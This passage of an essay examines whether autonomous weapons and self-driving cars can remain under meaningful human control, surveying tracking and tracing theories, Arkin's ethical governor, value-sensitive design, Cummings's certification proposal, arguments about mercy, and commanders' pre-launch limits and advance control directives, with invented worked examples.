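With equal weights, overtaking has the higher average score, 0.60 to 0.50. If the lawmakers count double, staying behind wins, 0.63 to 0.48. The actual framework also discourages paths that neglect any one party's reasons, which would count against overtaking here. Whoever sets the weights decides what the car does. The method at least lets other people see that choice and object to it, but they can't use it to work out which weights are right.

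### Control or merely good behaviour?

A machine that responds to all the right reasons behaves well, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that this is different from being under someone's control. They imagine a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and deliberately uses it in an unlawful attack. The weapon does what she wants in response to her reasons, and she understands what it will do, so it is under meaningful human control and she is guilty of the crime.

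That seems the right verdict on the commander. But if a conscientious officer used the same weapon, it would fail tracking, because it could not respond to her concern for civilians. Oddly, then, a war criminal could have control over a weapon that a decent officer would not. This is less absurd than it sounds, since only the criminal would get the intended result.

Veluwenkamp's reading seems to avoid the oddity, because a weapon used for a massacre does not track good reasons, whoever launches it. But the reading makes control harder to distinguish from good behaviour. We would normally say that someone who controls a machine can make it do something else, but a machine that tracked only good reasons would not have to change course when any particular person changed her mind. The tracing condition does require a person who understands the machine and answers for it, but she could do both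 even if she could no longer influence it.

Supporters have to choose whether tracking means responding to what particular people want, in which case they must say which people, or responding to what is right. Under the second option, "control" means only that a machine behaves well and has a responsible owner. The first option is closer to what "control" means, and it also explains why a court should try the commander.

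### The thermostat

Wood objects that the tracking condition is too strict. His office thermostat keeps the room at the 72°F he sets. If a colleague coming to a meeting has a medical condition and could fall ill in a cold room, Wood has a moral reason to turn up the heat. The thermostat cannot respond to that reason, yet it is plainly under his control. Wood is at fault if he forgets to turn it up and the colleague falls ill.

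Wood anticipates the reply that a thermostat is too simple to count as autonomous, so he imagines one with sensors that learns to keep the room at what feels like 72°F to him. On the day of the meeting he wears a thick sweater, so it cools the room, to his colleague's discomfort. Wood thinks he still controls the thermostat, even if he can change the setting only early in the morning. Similarly, a man who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun, though not where the bullets land, and is using it with gross negligence. Also, no rule of international law requires a weapon to track reasons.

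The best reply is that the tracking condition applies to people and machine together, and that the reasons it covers depend on the setting. In an ordinary office, the only relevant reason is usually comfort. When another comes up, Wood can recognise it and turn the dial, so the office as a whole tracks his reasons even if the thermostat can't detect them.

In the version with the morning-only dial, the cold room is Wood's fault if he knew about the visit at breakfast. But if his colleague telephones at noon to say that she is coming, he has a reason to warm the room and no way to do it. The temperature then seems to be out of his control, although he is still responsible for having installed such a thermostat. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon that nobody can recall is in the same position whenever the facts change after launch. Similarly, the man controls whether the gun fires but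 not whom it hits, and whom it hits matters more to the people nearby.

Wood adds that if wild shots are out of control, so is any bullet the wind can move. The threshold of reliability answers this objection, since a marksman can still hit what he has reason to hit when the wind deflects his bullet slightly. The learning thermostat is also a poor model for the weapons Wood defends, because he excludes weapons that learn while in use.

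Wood's objection still succeeds against a stricter reading, which requires every controlled machine to perceive moral reasons itself. A simple weapon could be under control without perceiving any moral reasons if it is used where nothing unexpected can happen. This example is close to Wood's own proposal, which relies on limits set before launch.

### Checking whether a machine tracks reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that a system respond to reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". Tracking is difficult to verify because it concerns what a machine would do in situations that may never have occurred. Asking the machine to explain itself doesn't solve this, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with its decision.

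Suryana and colleagues therefore tested whether changing the reasons in the prompt changed the decisions. They gave the cyclist scene to three vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, and ran each version of the prompt 30 times per model. When the prompt listed no human reasons, all three models stayed behind the cyclist every time. The researchers then added 13 considerations drawn from interviews with experts, including safety, legality, comfort and fairness. With these, the largest model, GPT-4.1, overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when it was also told to reason step by step. The smallest model never overtook without that instruction.

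They next put an oncoming car in the scene and ran GPT-4.1 30 times on every combination of five factors, such as the car's distance and whether the passenger was in a hurry. A statistical model fitted to all these decisions gives the chance of overtaking at a starting point, and then when only one factor differs from it:

| Circumstances | Chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Starting point: oncoming car 1.7 seconds away, nobody behind, cyclist followed for 12 seconds | 12.4% |
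| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds away | 74.3% |
| Another vehicle waiting behind | 34.9% |
| Cyclist followed for 24 seconds | 11.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| Model told to explain itself in a few sentences | 0.2% |

(At 1.7 seconds the model in fact hardly ever overtook, so the first figure is too high.)

The model's response to the oncoming car is what tracking requires. But the time spent close behind the cyclist, which the researchers varied because it makes cyclists uncomfortable, had no detectable effect, and a hurried passenger made the model more cautious. The largest drop came from limiting the length of the explanation, an irrelevant factor like the snow in the wolf photographs, since it gives a driver no reason to stay behind a cyclist.

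Longer explanations also slowed the model down. In an earlier round of the experiment, GPT-4.1 took about 17 to 20 seconds to answer when it could explain itself at any length, and four to six seconds when the length was limited. An oncoming car 8.5 seconds away would have passed before the longer answers arrived. These models were already out of date when the study appeared, and newer ones may respond faster and more evenly. Even so, the study chose its prompts by how well the model's answers matched the experts' advice to overtake, which settled whose reasons count before the test began.

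### Four properties for engineers

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) try to turn tracking and tracing into something engineers can build. They propose that a system under meaningful human control has four properties.

1. Its designers specify the situations in which it can operate and those in which it morally ought to, and they build it to stay within both limits. The paper calls this the *moral operational design domain*, after the car industry's term for the conditions that an automated vehicle can handle.
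2. People and machine have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities. A driver who thinks the car is steering, while the car's software treats her as in charge, shows what happens otherwise.
3. Nobody has more responsibility than authority over the system, or more authority than ability to use it.
4. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system knows that she is responsible for it, and investigators can later find the human decisions behind any outcome.

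The third property would have helped the safety driver in Tempe, whose employer gave her a task that people do badly. But it also brings back some of the direct human intervention that the redefinition was meant to make unnecessary. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want the relevant people to be able to influence the system throughout its operation and bring it back within its limits if necessary. For a car, this may mean having a driver who can take the wheel, but a weapon that has lost its radio link could not meet the requirement.

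*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested aspects of the last three properties on 24 drivers in a simulator. The car steered itself past slower traffic, but once in every automated trial it headed for a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a crash. In one mode, the driver and the software turned the wheel together, while in the other, the software stopped steering once the driver applied enough force to the wheel. After each trial, the drivers rated how strongly they felt in control, understood and responsible.

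The drivers reacted faster and kept a larger safety margin when they shared the wheel, which is some evidence that design can make intervention easier. But the researchers confirmed only one of the 15 links they had predicted between the ratings and the drivers' behaviour. Drivers felt that the car understood them less when they had to steer against it, though it was following a prerecorded path and had no understanding of them. Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure reported more control, the opposite of the prediction.

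A sample of 24 young people from one university may be too small to reveal weaker links, but the result is still a reason not to treat people's sense of control as evidence that they have it. Drivers also felt highly responsible in both modes, apparently because the researchers had told them that they were. Part of the fourth property may therefore be easy to satisfy without the third, and an operator who accepts responsibility for something she cannot prevent could easily become a moral crumple zone.

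### No chance to change the outcome

If a machine tracked the right reasons, people could keep nearly everything they wanted from autonomy. The machine could act faster than they can and work without a radio link, and one person could launch many machines. It would also prevent errors by itself, and tracing would identify someone accountable for the errors that remained.

People give up the ability to change the outcome at the time. Suppose a commander learns ten minutes after launch that a family has taken shelter in the building she chose as a target. The family will live if the weapon can detect them and is designed to hold fire. Otherwise, her knowledge makes no difference. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system may be under meaningful human control even if it doesn't always track its operator's reasons, as long as it sufficiently tracks those of other people, such as designers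 or legislators. Those people may have thought carefully about families in buildings, but they were deciding about a general type of case, perhaps years earlier, and didn't know about this family.

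## Building human control into the machine's design

If only the weapon can spare the family in the building, their lives depend on its designers. Some people therefore argue that designers exercise human control when they decide what a machine can and cannot do. Like supporters of tracking, they reject premise 3 of the dilemma, but they work on rules, specifications and tests instead of a new definition of control.

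*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) calls this *control by design* and distinguishes it from *direct control*, in which a person commands the machine or can override it while it is working. The US directive of 2012 required both. Developers had to test an autonomous weapon in realistic conditions, and a weapon that could not finish an attack in the time its operators intended had to break off or ask for instructions. But the Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive both requirements for an "urgent military operational need", which the directive did not define. Only the legal review of the weapon could not be waived.

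American rules for self-driving cars relied even more on design. In its 2018 guidance, the Department of Transportation no longer assumed that a vehicle would have a human driver, and states such as Florida and Arizona did not require one on board. California kept some direct control by requiring a link to a remote operator. Firlej and Taeihagh found that regulators mostly treated the human driver as a temporary backup. That approach is easier to accept for cars, which are not meant to hurt anyone, than for weapons, whose designers have to specify whom they may kill.

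### The ethical governor

The best-known attempt to write such a specification is the *ethical governor*, named after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype tested on a simulated drone. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons that would carry it out, and forces a "second opinion" before the drone fires. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), Arkin's group generally gets credit for the first working example of a machine that reasons explicitly about ethics.

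The governor works in five steps.

1. The drone's control software proposes an attack. The governor turns the sensor data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is near a medical facility". It stops here if the sensors are not certain enough what the target is.
2. It checks these statements against a list of prohibitions. Some come from the law of war, and changing them requires special two-key permission. Others are rules of engagement for the particular mission. A single violation blocks the attack.
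3. It looks for an obligation, meaning a rule of engagement that requires the attack. If it finds none, the drone does not fire.
4. It estimates the harm to civilians and buildings from each weapon and release point, starting with the most effective weapon, and searches for the least harmful option. It then compares that harm with the limit for a target of this importance.
5. If an option passes, the drone may attack in that way only. If none does, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason.

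In short, the drone may fire only if

p ≥ t, no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and h ≤ L(n)

where p is the sensors' certainty about the target and t is the certainty required for the mission. The expected harm from the option under consideration is h, and L(n) is the most harm allowed for a target whose military necessity is n, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the prototype, a target rated 1 justified no harm to civilians, a 2 justified low harm, a 3 or 4 medium harm, and a 5 high harm. These limits were purely hypothetical.

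### One convoy, checked step by step

In this invented case, a drone finds three enemy lorries parked on a road, with a clinic 120 metres to the east and a farmhouse 60 metres to the west. The commander has rated convoys as 2 and requires 95 percent certainty.

The sensors identify the lorries as the enemy's with 97 percent certainty, and nothing prohibits an attack on that stretch of road. The rules of engagement require drones to attack enemy convoys, so the governor goes on to estimate the harm.

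| Weapon and aim | Lorries destroyed | Harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb on the middle lorry | 3 | Damages the clinic | Blocked, because the law protects the clinic |
| Large bomb 40 metres further west | 3 | Medium: destroys the farmhouse | Blocked, because a 2 allows only low harm |
| Small missile at the first lorry | 1 | Low: may injure someone at the farmhouse | Permitted |

The drone fires the missile and destroys one lorry. It would not have fired if it had been only 93 percent certain. But if the commander had rated convoys as 3 before the drone took off, the governor would have allowed the second option, and the bomb would have destroyed the farmhouse with people inside.

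Arkin and colleagues ran similar cases. In one, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. Many people would approve of the result, but the same rule would not have protected the soldiers if they had been carrying the coffin along a road well away from any protected site. In another case, the drone found a convoy near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor chose a release point that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi.

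These tests show that the rules can work together as intended, but not that a drone could apply them in a real war, because the simulated drone always recognised the enemy correctly. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that accurate recognition is a "major assumption". *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that even people find it extremely hard to tell fighters from civilians when the fighters wear no uniform. A high threshold of certainty helps only if the drone's estimate of its certainty is accurate. Even then, a threshold of 95 percent allows attacks with a one in 20 chance of a mistake.

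The governor also judges each attack separately, so it could allow fifty low-harm attacks that together kill as many civilians as one it would have blocked. To address this, *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes keeping a running total of how far a machine has departed from acceptable behaviour. The paper also describes several successors to the governor, including one by Winfield and colleagues that simulates the outcomes of possible actions before choosing one. Arkin later adapted the governor to monitor conversations between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. He told the science writer Hyman that he did not know whether the US Defense Department intended to use the original.

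### Designing for values from the start

Arkin and colleagues describe the governor as largely a "bolt-on component", so engineers could add it to a weapon they had otherwise finished. *Value-sensitive design* starts earlier and makes moral values part of the specification. Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington developed the method, and Umbrello (2021), in *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control*, adapts it to autonomous weapons. It combines three kinds of investigation, which designers can repeat as the work goes on:

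- *conceptual*: which values are at stake, what they mean and how they might conflict
- *empirical*: what the people affected by the technology value, including those who will never use it
- *technical*: how the technology helps or obstructs those values, and how engineers could change it

Suppose a team wants its weapon to protect civilians. In the conceptual work, the team might conclude that this includes protecting their water supply. In the empirical work, the team might interview people who have lived through bombing and learn that families often shelter in public buildings. In the technical work, the team might then find that the weapon's camera cannot detect people indoors, and so program the weapon never to attack public buildings.

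A weapon may not serve the values its designers intended, so Umbrello uses a distinction by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. *Intended* values are those that designers mean to build in, and *realised* values are those that the system serves in use. A value is *embodied* only if designers built it in deliberately and it is supported when people use the system properly. One disastrous air strike therefore does not prove that the design was at fault, since false intelligence may have caused it. But if civilians keep dying when soldiers use the weapon as instructed, the designers have failed to embody the value of protecting civilians and must change the weapon.

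A machine that learns can also lose a value its designers gave it. Umbrello's example is a tax office that uses a learning algorithm to find possible fraud. The designers may forbid the algorithm to use ethnicity, but postcodes can serve as a substitute. Even without postcodes, the algorithm may learn prejudices from officials' past decisions. Umbrello therefore wants designers to monitor and revise a system for as long as people use it.

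Umbrello concludes that even full autonomy need not be a problem if both military planning and the design process constrain the weapon properly. Umbrello, De Bellis and Torres go further, arguing that sufficiently sophisticated autonomous weapons could become the only ethical means of waging war. The method does not support that conclusion. It requires designers to consult the people affected, but for a weapon these include enemy soldiers, as well as civilians in a country the buyer may not yet be fighting. It also doesn't specify whose values should prevail when they conflict, the same difficulty that arose with the car behind the cyclist.

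### Certifying the weapon instead of demanding an operator

Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who became a professor of robotics, thinks it is a mistake to demand human control in the last moments before an attack. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she proposes "meaningful human certification" instead. She cites as evidence two military accidents in which people were fully involved.

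In May 1999, during NATO's campaign in Yugoslavia, an American aircraft dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It killed three journalists and injured more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had provided the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process had failed to catch the error.

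In April 1994, American F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot both down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on a nearby radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the fighters from the same aircraft did not know. One investigation found 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

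Cummings distinguishes the two by how uncertain the situation was. The warehouse was a fixed target that planners could study for days or weeks. In such attacks, a team chooses the target and a senior official approves it with legal advice, so the most meaningful human control comes well before the pilot takes off. The pilot's main job is to get the weapon to the release point, and a missile can often do this better. A Tomahawk can hit a mapped building from more than 1,000 miles away, with no pilot to get tired or be killed.

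The pilots did not know what the moving helicopters were. People under such pressure tend to overlook information, and even an attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react. Yet in 2019 Cummings did not think that machines could do better. She showed that image-recognition software could fail to recognize a familiar vehicle in an unusual position, such as a school bus on its side, and vehicles often end up in such positions on a battlefield. She expected this problem to take a long time to fix but thought it was too early to say that it never would be fixed.

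Her proposal has two layers. In the *strategic* layer, people certify that a target is legitimate and specify under what conditions. In the *design* layer, the makers and the armed forces that buy the weapon must prove that it can identify and attack such a target better than a person would in similar circumstances. For moving or unexpected targets, she wants the weapon to be significantly better. She would also end the legal protection that shields American weapons manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents. She thinks armed forces would be obliged to use a weapon that met the standard, because it might detect a child in the last seconds of an attack and steer away when a human controller would have no time to react.

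The vignettes support her doubts about last-minute control, but their support for certification is mixed. A better weapon would still have hit the embassy, because the people who chose the target had picked the wrong building. Only her strategic layer could have prevented that error, and NATO's existing review process failed to catch it. A well-tested identification system might have saved the Black Hawks, but so might communication between two controllers aboard the same aircraft.

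Cummings's standard depends on testers being able to establish that a machine is better than a person, and Cummings admits that nobody has worked out how to do this for learning systems, military or civilian. Regulators had made little progress with cars by 2020, when Firlej and Taeihagh found no American requirement that a self-driving car pass even a basic "vision test". The standard is still useful because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to sell or use the weapon. They can probably meet that burden for a Tomahawk attack on a mapped building.

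### How much harm is too much?

Some of the law is relatively easy to program. Engineers can put the coordinates of every known hospital into a weapon and block it from firing at them. Proportionality is much harder, because it calls for a judgement about what is excessive. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) says that no known ethical governor could make the necessary inference.

Arkin's governor avoids the problem by leaving the hardest part to people, who rate the military importance of the target and decide how much harm each rating allows. The software then looks up the limit. A defender can call this a strength. Human commanders also have to decide how much harm they will accept, and lawyers can examine a written limit before it is used. The machine will also apply the limit consistently, which a tired or frightened officer might not do.

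But the right limit can change during the battle. The philosopher Miller (2025) points out that whether an attack is proportionate depends partly on what is at stake in winning, and that people disagree about this on moral grounds. Suppose the lorries in the convoy are carrying ammunition to the front, and then their only bridge collapses. Destroying them immediately is now worth much less, but the drone still uses their rating of 2 unless somebody updates it. The governor can apply a commander's earlier judgement exactly and still carry out an attack she would no longer approve.

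People can also write a bad limit into software, which can then apply it many times. Miller believes that the Israeli army has used AI targeting systems in Gaza with an extremely permissive version of proportionality, which put tens of civilians at risk for each militant. The record is disputed, and the systems he describes help people choose targets. If he is right, the problem was that people chose a rule that allowed too many deaths, not that the software ignored its rule.

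### Light-blue uniforms

Miller's deeper objection to programmed ethics is that a computer can detect physical things such as shapes, colours and movements but cannot recognise innocence, mercy or justice. Programmers must therefore give it *non-moral proxies*, physical signs that stand in for moral properties. His example is a rule that allows a robot to shoot only at two-legged figures who carry weapons, wear light-blue uniforms and are not close to other two-legged figures.

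The rule might work for a while in a war against an army that wears light blue. But it would also let the robot shoot a soldier who is walking towards it to surrender with his rifle still on his shoulder. The programmers could add an exception for raised hands, but a wounded man who can't raise his would still be in danger. Miller thinks that moral properties can't be reduced to physical ones and probably don't correlate reliably with them. Training the machine on more examples would only give it better proxies. In his view, such a robot merely applies the moral judgements of a few programmers and commanders.

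The second part of this argument does not follow from the first. Being four years old is not the same as being innocent, but a weapon that never fired at small children would spare a great many innocent people. A sign can be reliable without being what we care about, especially in a restricted setting. Soldiers also use signs, such as uniforms and rifles, because they cannot see a stranger's intentions.

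Unlike the robot, a soldier knows why the uniform matters. When she sees a man in light blue helping a child out of a burning house, she can recognise that the usual sign is misleading, even if nobody prepared her for this. The robot can do so only if its designers happened to anticipate a similar case or train it on one. Miller's objection is therefore strongest against using proxy-based weapons among civilians, where unexpected cases are common and a mistake is likely to kill someone who should have been spared. It does not rule out every such weapon. Miller would prohibit weapons that nobody can stop, but thinks that some weapons with a human supervisor may be acceptable under strict conditions.

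### Designers who are far from the battlefield

A designer makes every decision without seeing the attack. Umbrello acknowledges that designers often lose touch with a system once it is in use, and that one would hardly expect to find them at a forward military base. Patriot's automatic mode illustrates the danger, since its makers adapted it from a system meant for much less crowded skies.

Umbrello's answer is to keep redesigning. This works well enough for a tax office, which can correct an unfair assessment, but the first evidence that a weapon needs redesigning may be that it has killed a family. Enemies also have a reason to behave in ways the designers did not foresee. Once they learn that drones will not attack near clinics, for instance, they may park lorries there. The US directive's waiver for urgent need shows how control by design can fail in practice, since urgency is what tempts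 an army to use a weapon before testing is finished.

Designers can reduce the problem by leaving some choices to people nearer the battle. Arkin's governor does this by loading rules of engagement for each mission, and commanders can also limit where and when a weapon operates. But once the weapon is out of reach, nobody can judge the particular case it faces. A rule that protects civilians in most buildings may fail in one of them. People gain a machine that follows its rules quickly and consistently, but they give up the chance to notice when a rule does not fit.

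### Mercy that the law does not require

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, assume for the sake of argument that engineers have overcome all these problems and built a weapon that obeys the law better than any soldier, but they still object to it. The law of armed conflict allows soldiers to kill enemy combatants under certain conditions but never requires it, so a soldier with a lawful target in her sights remains free not to fire. That freedom disappears if a machine fires at every target the law permits.

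The main example comes from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. He admitted he was a poor shot, but also said that a man holding up his trousers is visibly a fellow creature, not a "Fascist". The philosopher Michael Walzer collected this and similar stories about soldiers who refused to kill someone they could lawfully have killed.

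Arkin's governor would not have spared the man on these grounds. He was neither wounded nor surrendering, so no prohibition protected him, and there were no civilians nearby. If the rules of engagement required drones to attack enemy soldiers in that area, the drone would have fired. The governor's third step is stricter than the law because it blocks attacks on lawful targets unless a rule requires them. But when a rule does require an attack, the step turns the law's permission into a duty. A commander can spare whole categories of people by leaving them off the list, but nobody can decide to spare an individual, such as this man, whose category is on it.

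One objection is that anger, fear and cruelty also lead some soldiers to break the rules and kill civilians or prisoners, so a machine that removed both mercy and cruelty might save lives overall. Nobody knows how often soldiers hold back as Orwell did, and a few memorable stories are not enough to estimate it. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that their argument does not depend on compassion producing better results, because they care about choice itself. As long as a person makes the decision, the attacker can refuse for any reason or none, and the person under attack can hope that she will. They think this possibility is part of human dignity and keeps war from becoming a process with a fixed outcome.

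Mercy requires more than an open outcome, however. Engineers could program a drone to spare one lawful target in ten at random, which would give the man with the trousers some reason to hope, but nobody would have shown him mercy. Orwell's decision seems valuable because he saw something about the man and acted on it. This is a good reason to want a person to make the decision, but only if that person can see the target and has time to think.

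Shany and Shereshevsky set the standard too low when they hold that a soldier who relies on an AI system's recommendation keeps the relevant freedom as long as she can formally reject it, even if she hardly ever does. An operator who spends five seconds approving a label on a screen would meet this standard, although she will never notice details such as a person's clothing. Their argument gives little support to that kind of supervision and much more to supervision by an operator who has a clear picture and no other targets waiting.

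They also accept two limits to their argument. If autonomous weapons greatly reduced death and suffering, that could outweigh the loss of choice. The argument would also be weaker against machines that imitated human restraint, though they see few signs that states plan to build such machines, and the restraint would still be programmed. The first concession seems right. It would be hard to tell the parents of a child killed by a frightened soldier that the army had rejected a safer weapon to preserve the soldier's freedom to be merciful.

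The loss of a soldier's freedom to hold back matters, and better engineering may not restore it. Designers can program a weapon to spare people who are bathing, asleep or half-dressed, but only once someone has thought of those cases. When Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was holding up his trousers as he ran, he was probably not following a rule he had made beforehand.

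## Setting limits before launch

Some writers place human control in the planning of each mission, because the officer who plans an attack may know things that a designer working years earlier could not, such as when farmers in the valley go home. Before releasing the weapon, the commander decides where it may go, how long it may stay active and what it may attack. Deveraux (2026), writing for the American armed forces, bases rules for using such weapons on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability, and concentrates on how people shape a mission's parameters. These writers also reject premise 3 of the dilemma, and their approach covers even weapons that are off the loop.

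Wood defends the view at length. He thinks the demand for human control over "individual attacks" is "a ban in disguise". Taken literally, it would forbid many anti-missile systems, which have to work without waiting for a person. It might even forbid a bomb that scatters several warheads over an area, since the crew cannot foresee exactly what will be under each one. (How much the law counts as a single attack is a separate dispute.)

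### Setting the rules and firing the weapon

Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh's article in The Conversation, *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*. In the *policy loop*, someone sets the rules about whom, where and how the weapon fights. In the *firing loop*, the weapon or its operator applies those rules to a target. The usual labels, "in", "on" and "off" the loop, describe only the firing loop. Nobody can stop a naval mine from exploding when a ship sets it off, so people are off its firing loop. But people decided where to lay it and what would trigger it, so they were in its policy loop. Nobody would be in the policy loop of a machine that worked out its own targeting rules without human review. Welsh wanted to ban such machines in advance.

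Welsh also wanted people in the firing loop whenever the pace of fighting allowed. Wood goes further and says meaningful control depends on the policy loop. Contributors to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, suggest dropping talk of loops because it falsely implies that a person watches the weapon continuously.

Having people in the policy loop is not enough to prevent mistakes. Welsh counts Patriot as a weapon under human policy control because programmers enter its targeting rules, yet in 2003 a Patriot system classified a British Tornado as a missile. Such rules are useful only if they suit the place where the weapon is used, which is a reason to let commanders adjust them for each mission.

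### From hardware to targets

The simplest limits in Wood's account are physical. A drone that carries one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a five-mile range cannot attack a city fifty miles away. A weapon without cameras for visible light cannot select people by race. The commander can choose a weapon with suitable limits, reduce what it carries, or program it to deactivate an hour after launch.

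*Operational constraints* restrict where and when the weapon works. Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can distinguish a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it at night, when enemy tanks are still in the field but farmers are very unlikely to be. A grenade cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians either, so before throwing one in a building, a soldier has to decide whether using grenades there is acceptable.

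*Targeting parameters* are the sensor features that the weapon must detect before it attacks. In areas where heavy civilian vehicles are unlikely, it may be enough to require that an object is loud, heavy and shaped like a tank. If they are more likely, the commander can also require a camera match, raise the confidence level the weapon needs, or upload a list of markings that identify objects it must never attack. The right settings also depend on ground conditions and visibility. A tank on soft ground may cause little vibration, so a weapon that always required a seismic match would not attack tanks there. Fog or smoke would make the camera less reliable.

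### Counting the bulldozers

An invented calculation shows how much these choices can matter. Suppose that the weapon examines every heavy civilian vehicle in its area once and has enough ammunition to attack each one that it mistakes for a tank. Then

expected wrongful attacks = area × look-alike vehicles per square kilometre × error rate

| Plan | Area (sq km) | Look-alikes per sq km | Error rate | Expected wrongful attacks |
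|---|---|---|---|---|
| By day | 4 | 0.5 | 30% | 0.6 |
| By day, with a camera added | 4 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.2 |
| At night | 4 | 0.02 | 30% | 0.024 |
| At night, over a larger area | 40 | 0.02 | 30% | 0.24 |

The weapon would make about six wrongful attacks in every ten missions by day but about one in every 42 at night, even though it is no better at recognising bulldozers at night. A commander who knew these figures and still sent it by day would have little reason to blame the weapon for the wrongful attacks.

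The answer depends on how accurate the estimates are. At harvest time, when farmers work late, there might be 0.3 vehicles per square kilometre at night instead of 0.02. The expected number of wrongful attacks then rises from 0.024 to 0.36, and the commander may not find out until afterwards. The error rate is also uncertain, especially when an enemy is trying to raise it. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) imagines a sensor that identifies cardboard cut-outs as an enemy truck with 95 percent confidence.

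The formula also leaves out how long the weapon searches. Suppose one look-alike vehicle enters the area every five hours during the night. A weapon that searches for an hour would meet an average of 0.08 vehicles that were already there and 0.2 that arrive later, which gives 0.084 expected wrongful attacks. Over ten hours, two vehicles arrive on average and the figure rises to 0.624. That is slightly more than the figure for a single daytime scan, so restricting the weapon to night-time use protects farmers only if the search is also short.

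### Extending a will or handing it over

Wood calls a machine *will-extending* if a person decides what to do and uses the machine to do it. Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends a weapon that can do it. The weapon hits each vehicle because of her decision. She has to understand the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. The more tightly she limits it, the more precisely it carries out her will.

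A *will-offloading* system is one to which people hand over the decision, typically software that recommends targets. The recommendation comes first, so it influences everything the person considers afterwards, and automation bias adds to the effect. Wood describes people who simply defer to the software as "cogs in a machine", even if they make the final choice in every attack. On this account, an operator who approves each target can have less control than an officer whose weapon is out of reach. Wood accepts that good design and training can reduce this harm.

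Wood's account of who should answer for an attack is persuasive. The officer chose where and when to use the weapon, knowing that it confused bulldozers with tanks. Wood says that if it hits a bulldozer despite her precautions, she controlled the weapon but not the outcome, like a soldier whose grenade kills a civilian he could not see. An investigator can still ask whether she took a reasonable risk.

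The account does less to prevent errors. Wood thinks people can control a weapon while using it with gross negligence, so an officer who sent the anti-tank weapon to a busy building site at noon would also be in control of it. The limits she sets protect civilians, but the concept of control does not determine how strict those limits should be. No one makes a decision about a particular tank crew either. The officer decided to destroy armoured vehicles in D-14, and she may never learn that one crew had climbed out and was waving a white cloth.

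People can also let software decide for them while setting the limits. An officer might let planning software suggest the area, the hour and the confidence threshold, and then accept all three without much thought. Wood argues that someone deploying an autonomous weapon must consider the whole context beforehand, but an officer in a hurry may not do so, and the weapon would then follow limits that nobody had really chosen.

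### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes an *advance control directive*, which could make this less likely. It would record what a commander authorises an autonomous system to do when people cannot intervene. It resembles the advance care directives that patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later become unable to decide for themselves. People might be unable to intervene because the system is out of contact, acts too fast to follow, or acts so slowly that nobody could stay attentive, like an undersea vehicle on a long patrol.

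The directive would describe the machine, the conditions it can work in and the missions it may carry out. It would set out the legal rules that apply, the commander's goals and how much risk she accepts. It would also divide responsibility for the machine's functions between the manufacturer and the commander. The rest would cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records the system must keep for later review.

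Before signing, the commander would rehearse missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would speed up the undersea patrol, and slow down a cyber defence system's near-instant decisions so that she could examine each one. They would also run a swarm through many situations and study the results. The rehearsals should cover what the machine fails to do as well as what it does. For example, the commander may have to decide whether an uncrewed vessel should reveal its position to help people on a stranded boat. Devitt thinks this work suits someone patient and attentive to detail, who may be quite unlike a traditional battlefield commander.

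The medical comparison also suggests when a signature should count. A care directive carries more legal weight if the patient had repeated, well-informed conversations with medical experts rather than just one. If someone misled her, it may not express her choice. Likewise, Devitt argues that a commander who received only part of the relevant information cannot be fully responsible for what she authorised. An officer who never learned about the 30 percent error rate, for instance, did not really accept the risk to bulldozer drivers.

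But Devitt says advance care directives have been of only some use, for example to dementia patients, and that a wealth of evidence shows no link between them and the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition can change quickly, in ways that no earlier conversation covered. Devitt hopes machines will be easier to plan for, because people can restrict them to a few functions and, unlike patients, they will not change their minds. These differences may help in planning for a robot that searches a collapsed mine, one of her less controversial examples, but they help less in a battle, where the enemy tries to create situations the plan did not cover.

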